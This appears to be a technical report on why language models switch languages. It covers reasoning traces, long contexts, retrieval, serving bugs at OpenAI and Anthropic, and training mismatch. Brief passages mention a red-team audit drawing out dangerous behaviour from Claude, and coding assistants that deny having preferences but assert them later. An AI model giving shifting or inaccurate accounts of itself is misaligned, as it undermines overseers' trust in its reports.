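| The question is in a language the model handles poorly, and the trace is in English | Harmless, often helpful | Strong: Wang and colleagues' experiment on three models, and a consistent link in Lin and Jurgens' larger collection |
| The foreign words have the right meaning in context | Harmless | Moderate: a link with correct answers in both of Lin and Jurgens' collections, but no direct test |
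| The foreign words are a technical term or a stock phrase | Harmless | Limited: Li and colleagues' examples from one model |
| The question is in English or Chinese, and most of the trace is in a different script | Worrying | Moderate: accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues forced this, but a model that switches by itself may do so for a good reason |
| The text makes no sense in any language | Worrying | Moderate: a clear difference between two runs, but for one model and 100 questions |
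| The language changes completely after the model fails to find a solution | Worrying, mainly because the problem is hard | Limited: Li and colleagues' observations of one model, without a failure rate |
| The language changes every few words | Slightly worrying | Weak: a small effect in one collection and none in another |
| The mixture sounds natural | Almost nothing | A very small negative effect in one collection and none in another |

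The meaning of the foreign words deserves the most attention because a reader can check it directly, translating if necessary. In the counting problem, the Chinese lines correctly continue the English reasoning. If they had repeated a finished step, changed a number or moved to another problem, that would have been an identifiable error in any language.

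## Whether long contexts make switching more likely

A long transcript has more chances to contain a language switch than a short one, even if the model is as stable at the end as at the beginning. If the chance of a switch is q at every token, the chance of at least one switch in n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses a made-up rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Tokens the model writes | Chance of at least one switch |
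|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |
| 300,000 | 95.0% |

Only the tokens that a model writes count toward its chance of switching. A model that reads a 100,000-token document and then writes a 1,000-token answer still has about a 1% chance of switching, unless the long document has made it less stable. A switching rate per written token that rises as the context grows would be evidence of that instability.

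At this rate, one switch in a 100,000-token session is unremarkable. If switches were independent, about 26% of such sessions would have two or more, and about 0.4% would have five or more. In practice, one foreign word makes the next more likely, so a cluster of switches within a few lines is closer to a single event than to several independent ones.

### Switches per token in reasoning traces

Li and colleagues grouped QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to the Chinese version of MATH500 by length. Longer responses had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of text outside the prompt's language. But harder problems also had longer responses, and difficulty may itself promote mixing, so these results can't show whether length has an effect of its own. Comparing long and short attempts at the same problem would help, but Li and colleagues used greedy decoding and so had only one attempt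 per problem.

Both measures can also rise with length in a model whose behaviour never changes. A trace usually starts in the prompt's language, so the foreign share starts at zero and grows until departures and returns balance. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per token of leaving the prompt's language and a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning. The foreign share then averages 3.6% over a 1,000-token trace and 8.3% over a 10,000-token one, and switches per 10,000 tokens rise from 1.3 to 1.7. This effect was probably small for QwQ-32B-Preview, because its foreign passages averaged only about 19 tokens and the balance would have come early. Dividing the number of departures by the number of tokens written in the prompt's language avoids the problem.

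Differences between models can easily outweigh the effect of length. In runs that Li and colleagues cut off at 4,096 tokens, QwQ-32B averaged 3,420 tokens per Chinese problem, while the earlier preview version averaged 1,580. But in their main comparison, QwQ-32B switched less often, about once every 586 tokens, compared with about once every 217 for the preview.

Some models stay in one language through very long reasoning traces. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), most models usually reasoned in the language chosen for them on AIME competition problems. Qwen3-8B did so in 78.7% to 100% of its responses, depending on the language. Another model in the study gave AIME responses two to four times as long as its responses on an easier test.

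### Long conversations in another language

Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) tested whether models follow a user who changes language partway through a conversation (*Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*). They translated 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. In one version, the whole history was in one of these languages and the user's last message was in English. The table gives the percentage of replies in English.

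| Model | 3–5 turns | 7–9 turns | 11 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.2 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.4 | 75.0 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.1 | 54.0 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Command R+ | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro clearly followed the user's language less often in longer conversations. The evidence that DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same is weaker than its p-value of 0.04 suggests, because the test seems to count four translations of the same conversation as separate cases. GPT-5 was stable. Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ nearly always kept to the language of the conversation history, so their rate of following the user could hardly fall further.

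Longer conversations in this test also contain more foreign text, so Gemini's decline could come from the amount of Spanish or Arabic in the context rather than the context's length. The user, not the model, changed language in this test. Claude Opus 4.5 normally answers an English question in Spanish if the conversation has been in Spanish. A system instruction to use the language of the latest message hardly changed this, with 7.1% of its replies in English compared with 7.7% without the instruction.

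The models replied in the language of the user's last message much more reliably when the history was in English and the last message was in one of the four other languages, doing so in 88% to 99% of replies.

### Foreign documents

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and adds them to the prompt, often puts foreign text in front of a model without the user seeing it. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, varied the language of the documents while keeping the question and instructions in one language. They also ran the test with and without four worked examples, which were always in the language of the question. These are the percentages of Llama3-8B's answers in that language, on questions that require combining facts from several passages:

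| Question | Same-language documents, no examples | Same-language documents, four examples | English documents, no examples | English documents, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 98.1 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 68.4 |
| Arabic | 99.3 | 95.4 | 97.6 | 85.4 |
| Russian | 99.1 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 80.2 |

English documents lowered the figure in every row. *MLAIRE* (2026) reports the same pattern after replacing passages in the user's language with English passages that mean the same thing. An answer in the wrong language may still be correct, and *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) separately counts correct answers given in the passage's language.

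The language of an answer does not always show which text influenced it. When Li, Xu and Xie gave the models Arabic or Russian documents and a question in another language, most of the wrong-language answers were in English. An investigator who finds an unexpected English answer should therefore check the context for text in any foreign language, not only English.

The first two columns of figures come closest, in these studies, to showing an effect of length without foreign documents. The worked examples lengthened the prompt and were in the right language, yet fewer answers stayed in that language. Li, Xu and Xie attribute this partly to longer reasoning. But the examples may also have changed the form of the answers, and the researchers attribute more than half of the wrong-language outputs to differences in how the model wrote names. Their sample Chinese question has novelists' names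 in Latin letters, so some apparent switches may be names the model left untranslated.

Their breakdown by length of reasoning shows no steady decline either. With Chinese questions and English documents, 68.5% of responses with fewer than 50 tokens of reasoning were in Chinese, as were 73.3% of those with more than 200. With Arabic or Russian documents, the Chinese share was lower for the shortest and longest reasoning than for reasoning of medium length. The longest group contained only about 15 to 20 responses in each case, and 200 tokens is very short for current reasoning models.

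Even a short prompt can contain enough foreign text to change the language of an answer. Marwah and colleagues did this by putting a single Hindi sentence before English trivia questions.

### Switches without foreign text to copy

A switch into a language that appears nowhere in the context is harder to explain, but it can happen in a short one. *OLA* gave models short Korean questions containing some English words. On average, 5.37% of the replies contained sentences in an unrelated third language, such as Japanese or Russian, and 2.54% contained stray characters from such a language. These intrusions were more common in models that had undergone preference training than in base models.

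Reports from long sessions are mostly anecdotes. In *Agent responds in Japanese when I ask questions in Chinese*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes an assistant that answered correctly in Chinese, then switched to Japanese mid-conversation. The user had no Japanese in the project files or the conversation and had set no language rule. A single report can't show whether the conversation's length mattered, and a user may not see everything the tool adds to the prompt.

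*One ruler to measure them all* (2025) tested models on finding facts and counting words in long texts in many languages. The models became less accurate at counting words as the texts grew longer, but language mixing was confined to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and almost entirely to Polish. If length alone caused mixing, it should have appeared in more languages. The study does not break down the mixing by text length, so length may still have contributed in Polish.

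Research on other kinds of drift gives some reason to suspect an effect. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that current models have trouble keeping to a user's constraints over conversations of 50 turns, and "answer in German" is such a constraint. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, describe coding assistants that deny having any preferences at first but assert them after hours of work. But *Drift No More?* (2025) found that departures from a user's goals levelled off over many turns, and that reminders reduced them. None of these results is about language, and a model could lose track of a formatting rule and still write good English.

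### Conversations between two Claude models

The best-known case of a model's language changing over a long conversation comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model. Researchers connected two copies of Claude and gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". The copies usually began by discussing consciousness, then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved to spiritual themes, and they commonly included Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. In one of 200 conversations, the spiral emoji appeared 2,725 times.

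In the transcripts Anthropic published, the Sanskrit consists of isolated words in Latin letters, such as "Namaste" and "Tathagata", so a check for non-Latin script would miss it. Another transcript, from an audit in which a tester tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, begins with a plan for a criminal network and ends with "Tathagata" and three Chinese characters, each with a gloss in brackets. Claude reached this spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of such audits, so having a task did not always prevent it.

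This looks more like a stable pattern than a breakdown. The same progression occurred in most of the open-ended conversations, and Anthropic calls it an "attractor state" that emerged without intentional training. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish for *Claude Finds God*, describes it as a feedback loop. Each copy's output becomes the other's input, so a Sanskrit word or an emoji from one makes the other more likely to produce them too. The words also suit the topic, so the switch has an evident reason, unlike a stray Korean sentence in a software report.

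Conversations between two copies of the same Claude model end differently in later models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later experiments with 200 conversations per model, reports that 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in the spiritual state, which disappeared in the 4.5 and later models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations, the two copies remained coherent but kept repeating that they were unable to stop. All these conversations lasted 30 turns, so length alone cannot explain the differences.

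When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, the end of the conversation may be useless to a reader, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests damaged weights or faulty software. The experiments are also weak evidence about ordinary use, where a person keeps adding new material. When the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual exchanges began.

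### Compaction

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Many coding tools handle this limit with compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains how compaction works in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. When the window is nearly full, the software prompts the model to summarise the conversation, clears the context, and starts again with the summary as the first message.

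OpenAI investigated Codex after users complained that it had become worse. Its tests confirmed that performance declined as the number of compactions in a session increased. The company changed the software to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning that long conversations and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. This finding concerned the quality of Codex's work. OpenAI traced the language switches in the same period to a separate bug in how the software chose tokens.

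Compaction could make a language switch more or less likely. The summary might omit the user's request for answers in German, or it might be in English after a German conversation. But it might also leave out a foreign-language document that had been influencing the model. Anyone investigating a switch after compaction should read the summary, because the model no longer has the original conversation. They should also measure the context length from the summary onwards, since a day-long session may have a fairly short context when the switch happens.

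Software can damage a long session in other ways too. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding assistant, to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive until a fix in April. The reported symptom was again poor quality rather than a change of language.

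### A test for one model

None of these studies kept the task the same, added different amounts of neutral text, and counted switches per token. For current models, that leaves the effect of length alone unknown. Someone with access to a model could measure it as follows:

1. Choose a few hundred questions in one language, with answers of roughly similar length.
2. Put each question after 0, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of unrelated text in the same language, with no foreign names, quotations or code.
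3. Keep the model version, temperature, cut-offs and instructions the same, turn compaction off, and run each question many times.
4. Count the first departure from the question's language in each answer, and divide the total by the number of tokens written in that language up to those points.
5. Repeat the test with foreign text of the same length, to measure how much the language of the context matters.

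The neutral text needs to be chosen carefully because it can change how models answer. When Marwah and colleagues put an English paragraph from Wikipedia before their trivia questions, the share of "I don't know" and similar replies rose from between 6.6% and 35.2% to between 42.4% and 99.8%, depending on the model. The models seem to have treated the paragraph as the source for the answer. Clearly separating the padding from the question may prevent this, and a pilot run should check that accuracy and answer length stay about the same with padding as without it. If the padding turns full answers into short refusals, the test no longer compares the same task.

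Detecting a change in the rate of rare switches takes a lot of text. If a model normally switches once per 100,000 tokens, detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% reliability takes about 2.3 million output tokens at each context length. That much text should contain about 23 switches at the normal rate and 45 at the doubled rate. With 1,000-token answers, this means about 2,300 answers per context length, or eight runs of roughly 290 questions. Testing a model that switches more often would take fewer answers.

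A higher rate of switching after neutral padding would show that long inputs make switching more likely in that setup, but the cause could still be outside the model's weights. A provider may handle long requests on different servers, as Anthropic has done with Claude, so the test should record the server or run on one machine. Long outputs would need a separate test, with answers of different lengths to equally difficult tasks, that compares the rate of switching near the beginning and near the end.

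## Checking for faults in the software that runs the model

A serving fault can put foreign text into an answer even when the model's weights are exactly as the developer intended. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained three such incidents, all involving faults that affected how the software chose the next token.

### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started giving some users answers that began sensibly but would then "devolve into nonsense", as one user wrote in a post that Gizmodo quoted. Much of the nonsense was in English. One answer to "What is a computer?", reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?*, includes the phrase "a mouse of science".

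Other replies mixed languages. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* quotes one that begins in readable "Spanglish", with a promise to be "crystal clear como l'eau", which adds a French word. It continues with "Would it glad your clicklies to grape-turn-tooth" and ends by repeating "Happy listening!" over and over.

The Spanglish alone is weak evidence of a fault. A news report in the AI Incident Database (2024) says that ChatGPT mixed Spanish and English without being asked. But this reply contains the phrase "keeping the intertwined Spanglish vibrant", so the style may already have been part of the conversation. The invented words and endless repetition are much stronger evidence of a fault.

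OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces ChatGPT's nonsensical responses to a bug introduced by an optimization. Kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. In OpenAI's simplified account, the model then chose "slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens. If that is literally true, it explains the nonsense, because neighbouring token numbers can stand for unrelated words in different languages.

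Seven minutes after its first public notice, OpenAI reported that it had identified the issue, and it then released a fix. According to its status page, service returned to normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice, but Gizmodo reported a time about nine hours later than the one on the status page. OpenAI did not publish the number of users affected or the exact error in the kernels.

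### Claude's stray Thai and Chinese characters

In August and September 2025, three bugs overlapped in the systems that run Claude. Anthropic links only one of them to foreign characters in Claude's output. The table summarises Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| | Misrouting | Output corruption | Top-k bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Some requests went to servers set up for contexts of 1 million tokens | Tokens that should be rare sometimes got a high probability | The most probable token sometimes disappeared |
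| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Scale | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | No figure | No figure |
| Repair | Corrected routing from 4 September | Rollback on 2 September | Rollbacks from 4 September, then a new method |
| Foreign characters | None reported | Thai and Chinese | None reported |

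The output corruption began with a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Someone who had asked a question in English might see "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of the answer. The same bug put obvious syntax errors into program code, so it wasn't specifically a language fault.

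This bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 only from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock. A Thai word in an Opus 4.1 answer from 31 August, or in any answer through Bedrock, therefore needs another explanation.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first. In August 2025, engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the top-k bug. This second bug made approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, sometimes return completely wrong results.

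If the software drops only the top token, the next candidates are usually reasonable words in the same language. This may be why Anthropic does not connect the top-k bug with foreign characters, though the bug could still lead the model to output a foreign token that ranked second.

### How one wrong score produces a foreign word

Suppose that at some point in an answer an English token has a score of 10 and a Thai token has a score of −4. If these are the only candidates and the temperature is 1, the Thai token's chance is

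exp(−4) / (exp(10) + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.00000083

This is less than one in a million. If an error adds 13 to the Thai token's score, the score becomes 9 and the chance becomes

exp(9) / (exp(10) + exp(9)) ≈ 0.27

The Thai token now has about a 27% chance of being chosen, though only one score is wrong and every weight in the model is correct. Each additional point multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7, so 13 points multiply them by more than 400,000.

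A top-p cut-off would normally remove the Thai token. Anthropic typically sets p to 0.99 or 0.999, and the English token's probability exceeds both before the error. After the error, the English token has only 73% of the probability, so the software must include the Thai token to reach 99%. The next table shows how large the error must be for this to happen.

| Error added to the Thai score | Chance of the Thai token | Survives p = 0.99 | Survives p = 0.999 |
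|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00008% | No | No |
| 7 | 0.09% | No | No |
| 8 | 0.25% | No | Yes |
| 10 | 1.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | 26.9% | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | 73.1% | Yes | Yes |

The cut-off uses the corrupted scores, so it treats them as the model's true scores. In the last row, the Thai token ranks first, so greedy decoding would choose it every time. The cut-off would also give no protection against a fault that occurs after it, when the software picks the token.

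Rounding can't change a score by 13 points. Anthropic uses bf16 for Claude's probabilities, a 16-bit format that can represent numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of one-sixteenth, so rounding moves a score near 10 by at most about 0.03. That can swap two nearly tied tokens, but a 13-point change requires a more serious mistake, such as reading a score from the wrong place in memory. Anthropic has not published the size of the errors in its own case.

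### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases had not shown the problem.

Benchmarks can miss faults in the software that runs a model, partly because, according to Anthropic, Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a Thai greeting halfway through a mathematics problem and then continues correctly, it still gets full marks on a benchmark that checks only the final answer.

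The faults were also intermittent, and the benchmark scores were noisy. Suppose a fault puts a stray character from an unexpected script into 1% of answers and makes one in ten of those answers wrong. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. The score of a model that normally gets 80% right varies by about 1.3 points by chance, so nobody would notice the drop. But about ten of the 1,000 answers would contain a stray character, and a search for unexpected scripts would find them.

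The bugs overlapped, and each caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the reports harder to interpret. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

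Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, though a company using such tests must decide how many characters should trigger an alarm. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and it planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, because a test on a separate healthy server can't detect a routing error.

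### Codex's switch to Korean

On 31 October 2025, OpenAI published the results of its investigation into complaints about Codex. Besides the problems with compaction, Tibo describes a bug that made the assistant switch languages partway through its final answers.

In the published example, Codex explains in English that a function only helps to create demonstration data. In the last sentence, it switches to Korean, with a few English programming terms, and says that anyone who removes the function should change the data-creation code to call a particular command directly. OpenAI describes the switches as mid-sentence, though this one comes between sentences.

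The bug was in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose at each step, usually to make its output follow a required format. According to OpenAI, the bug made the sequence of tokens "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the sequences the model had learned from. OpenAI does not give the details, but the text may have looked normal to a reader. For example, software might force a model to write "helper" as "help" and "er" when it would normally use a single token. The word would look the same, but the model would have to continue from an unfamiliar sequence.

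A software fault caused this switch, even though it looks like the harmless language mixing of a reasoning model that is working properly. The Korean sentence follows naturally from the English and gives specific advice. A switch that makes sense in context therefore doesn't rule out a software fault.

OpenAI estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. If it affected sessions at random, a user with 100 sessions had at most about a 22% chance of encountering it. OpenAI said a fix would reach users over the next couple of days, but did not say when the bug began.

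To find the fault, OpenAI expanded the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. Engineers examined more than 100 reports a day, while a dedicated team proposed possible causes and tested them one by one. Employees switched to the same setup as customers, and engineers removed more than 60 optional settings to reduce the number of places where a fault could go unnoticed.

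### When generation and training disagree

Software can also cause trouble before a model is finished. Reinforcement learning generally uses one program to generate the model's attempts quickly and another to calculate how to change its weights. In a training–inference mismatch, the two programs disagree about a token's probability. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures it for each token:

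δ = ln P_training(token) − ln P_generation(token)

A value of 0 means that both programs give the token the same probability. At 1 or −1, one program gives it about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

The two programs often use different code for the same mathematics. Computers also round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many other requests the machine is processing.

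These small differences can change which token ranks first. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the training program gave a colon and a line break a probability of about 56%, ranking them above "that". Both continuations are good English, so a reader would not suspect a mismatch.

A mismatch also means that the model is trained on text that the training program would have generated with slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such text as nominally on-policy but actually off-policy, meaning that it comes from a different policy, or set of token probabilities, from the one being trained.

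To test whether this mismatch matters, the zero-mismatch study built VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. It then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used generation program. With vLLM, the average reward on training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753. Since the mismatch was the only difference between the runs, this is strong evidence that it can ruin training by itself. The study did not measure language switches.

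A mismatch during training can leave lasting damage in the weights. Running the finished model on perfect software will not remove it.

### A single token before a collapse

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan, connects mismatch more directly with strange text. It describes a model that handles text, images and sound. When the team used reinforcement learning to improve image understanding, the model's attempts began to contain noisy and garbled tokens. The report does not include a count of foreign-language tokens.

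The team found that a whole sequence often collapsed after a severe mismatch in a few tokens, or even one. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generation program but only about 0.01 in the training program, while the average difference for the other tokens in the sequence was around 0.001. The error then spread through the rest of the sequence.

A fault like this is hard to see in an average. In an attempt of 1,000 tokens, if 999 differences are 0.001 and one is 0.39, the average rises only from 0.001 to 0.0014. The team tried several standard corrections for the mismatch, but these delayed the trouble by only a few training steps.

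They then added two filters that discarded whole attempts. One removed any attempt containing a token whose two probabilities differed by more than a set limit. The other removed attempts with unusually high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. According to the report, the filters kept the noisy data out of training.

The team's explanation is a feedback loop in which training on an unlikely token makes that token more likely to appear again. Entropy and mismatch rose together in the experiments, which is consistent with this explanation but does not show which caused the other. The filters' success supports the explanation, but they were used together, so their separate contributions are unclear.

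### Stray tokens in ZAYA1-8B

A garbled token can also appear without a mismatch. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes short bursts of gibberish in the reasoning of a model from the American company Zyphra. In its seven examples, an unrelated token appears while the model is working through brackets and underscores. Three of these tokens are Chinese characters, one is Ethiopic, one belongs to a script for Indigenous languages of Canada, and two are unused placeholders in the vocabulary. The reasoning mostly continues as if the token were not there.

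Because the placeholders belong to no language, it is unlikely that the model had begun to think in Chinese, as a Chinese character alone might suggest.

To find such tokens, Washbourne and colleagues used a filter with two conditions:

- The token's probability is at least 2 nats below an equal share of the vocabulary. ZAYA1-8B has 262,272 tokens, so the limit is about 1 in 1.9 million.
- The token has a high number in the vocabulary, which is a rough sign that it is rare.

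Low probability alone would be a poor test for a fault. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that unlikely words such as "wait" and "however" can help a model explore a different line of reasoning. Rarity alone would also be a poor test, because it would flag a good answer in Amharic.

In traces with a flagged token, entropy tended to be high before that token, perhaps because the problem was hard, and rose sharply around it. The three most likely tokens at that point had a combined median probability of 70%, and the top one was usually a sensible word, most often "the". The remaining probability was spread over a very large number of tokens. Each was extremely unlikely, but there was a real chance that one of them would be chosen.

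A longer response is more likely to contain a stray token. Early in ZAYA1-8B's reinforcement learning, the median response was about 17,600 tokens long. At that length, a chance of 1 in 80,000 per token would put at least one stray token in about a fifth of responses.

Reinforcement learning can make such an accident more common, because it rewards gibberish in a successful attempt just as it rewards foreign words. Washbourne and colleagues thought this likely but did not measure the effect. They also considered their filter too imprecise to use for deciding which attempts should lose their reward.

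The proposed remedy is min-p sampling, which removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a fraction of 0.00001, the share of flagged responses from the worst test version of the model fell from 19.9% to 0.1%. Much of that drop follows from arithmetic, because whenever the most likely token has a probability above about 5%, min-p removes every token improbable enough for the filter to flag. The result shows that min-p removes these tokens, but not that it improves the model's reasoning.

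Min-p would not have protected Claude. In the example with the Thai token, min-p would remove the token at its correct score of −4, but the error raises the token's probability to more than a third of the English token's, well above the cutoff.

Using min-p during training can also create a new mismatch. Min-p removes some tokens, which raises the probabilities of the rest, and the training program has to make the same adjustment. Washbourne and colleagues recommend sending that program a record of which tokens min-p kept.

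They already did something similar for the model's internal routing. Each layer of ZAYA1-8B has 16 groups of weights, called experts, and sends each token to one of them. A tiny numerical difference between the generation and training programs can send the same token to different experts, which may change its probability considerably. They recorded these choices during generation and reused them in training, which made the process much more stable. Together with greater precision in some calculations, this raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities above 0.9996.

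### Replaying a suspicious answer

Stray tokens caused by unlucky sampling can look the same as those caused by a serving fault. Washbourne and colleagues argue that numerical errors and corrupted memory tend to have lasting effects, unlike the brief gibberish they studied. But Claude often recovered from mistakes caused by serving faults, so a quick recovery does not rule out a fault.

Comparing token probabilities is more reliable. It requires a reference implementation, a simple version of the software that gives up speed for predictable results. VeXact shows how to build one by using the same model code as the training program and always adding numbers in the same order, so that other requests on the machine cannot affect the result.

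An investigator loads the original weights into the reference implementation, runs the recorded tokens through it, and reads the probability it assigns to each token. This is better than generating a new answer because it works even if the fault is intermittent and does not recur. With Claude's top-k bug, for example, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

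The most useful comparison is at the first foreign token:

| Probability in the original run | Probability in the reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very low | A serving fault raised the token's probability |
| Very low, but allowed by the cut-off | Very low | An unlucky draw |
| Very low, and excluded by the cut-off | Very low | A fault in the step that picks the token |
| High | High | Something in the weights or the preceding tokens |

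Often nobody has saved the original probabilities, but the sampling settings may be enough to reveal a fault. If top-p was 0.99 and the reference run gives the English token a probability of 99.99992%, working software could not have chosen the Thai token. Even one such case is strong evidence of a fault if the recorded settings and weights are correct. If the Thai token is close to the cut-off, the case is only weak evidence, because small numerical differences can put the token on either side.

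A result in the last row of the table doesn't rule out a software fault. In the Codex case, the earlier tokens formed an unfamiliar sequence, so a correctly running copy of the model might also assign a high probability to Korean after them. The investigator should therefore convert the visible text back into tokens in the normal way and score it again. If the Korean becomes unlikely, the fault is probably in the software that chose the earlier tokens. If it remains likely, the cause may be foreign text in the context or something the model learned from bad training data.

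### Grouping cases and rolling back

Once investigators have several cases, they can look for what the records have in common, such as a server, a type of hardware or a software release. The number of cases in a group means little without the number of requests the group handled. Suppose nine of twelve language switches came from servers that handle 5% of the traffic. If switches were equally likely on every request, those servers would account for fewer than one of the twelve on average, so they are worth investigating.

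Repeated reports from one person should not count as separate cases. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, but some had many more. Trying again in the same conversation is also a poor test of whether a fault is gone, because the new message will usually go to the same server.

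A difference between groups does not always explain a fault. When OpenAI tested Codex on each type of hardware, it found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them. It also compared the raw tokens that different software versions had sent to the model over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools, and further analysis found no effect on performance.

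Rolling back the suspected change both tests the explanation and protects users. Anthropic ended the output corruption this way on 2 September. If a fault used to appear in one request in 1,000, about 3,000 comparable requests without it are good evidence that the rollback worked, since at the old rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no faults. The requests should go through the same servers under similar load, because some faults appear only when a machine is busy.

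If rolling back a change stops the problem, that change exposed the fault but may not contain it. Restoring Anthropic's old workaround, for example, would have hidden the top-k bug again without repairing it. Engineers should keep the original failing case to test the eventual fix.

Outsiders can't roll back the serving software, but they can sometimes run the same model elsewhere. This is how nostalgebraist showed that much of DeepSeek-R1's illegible reasoning came from one company's setup. For a closed model, outsiders can sometimes compare the developer's own service with a cloud platform, which may use different hardware and software. If a language switch appears repeatedly on one but never on the other, with the same model version, prompt and settings, the serving software is the most likely cause.

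## Checking for faults in the training data

If working software also gives the foreign text a high probability, and nothing in the context explains it, the model may have learned the switch from faulty training data. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, for example, early versions sometimes answered in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish when the prompt was entirely in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described the behaviour but gave no cause. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) linked it to badly paired examples in the fine-tuning data.

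### Turning activations into words

The investigators used a tool called a natural language autoencoder. As a model reads, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token. This list, an activation, holds information that the model may use later, but people cannot read it directly. The autoencoder uses two further models to translate it into words and back:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and generates a description a few hundred tokens long.
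2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation.

The error is the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the original activations from those descriptions. Training doesn't give either model a correct answer about what an activation means.

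Plain copies of Claude could not do this at first, and the verbalizer produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries of text passages that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the full training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

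### A language named before the reply

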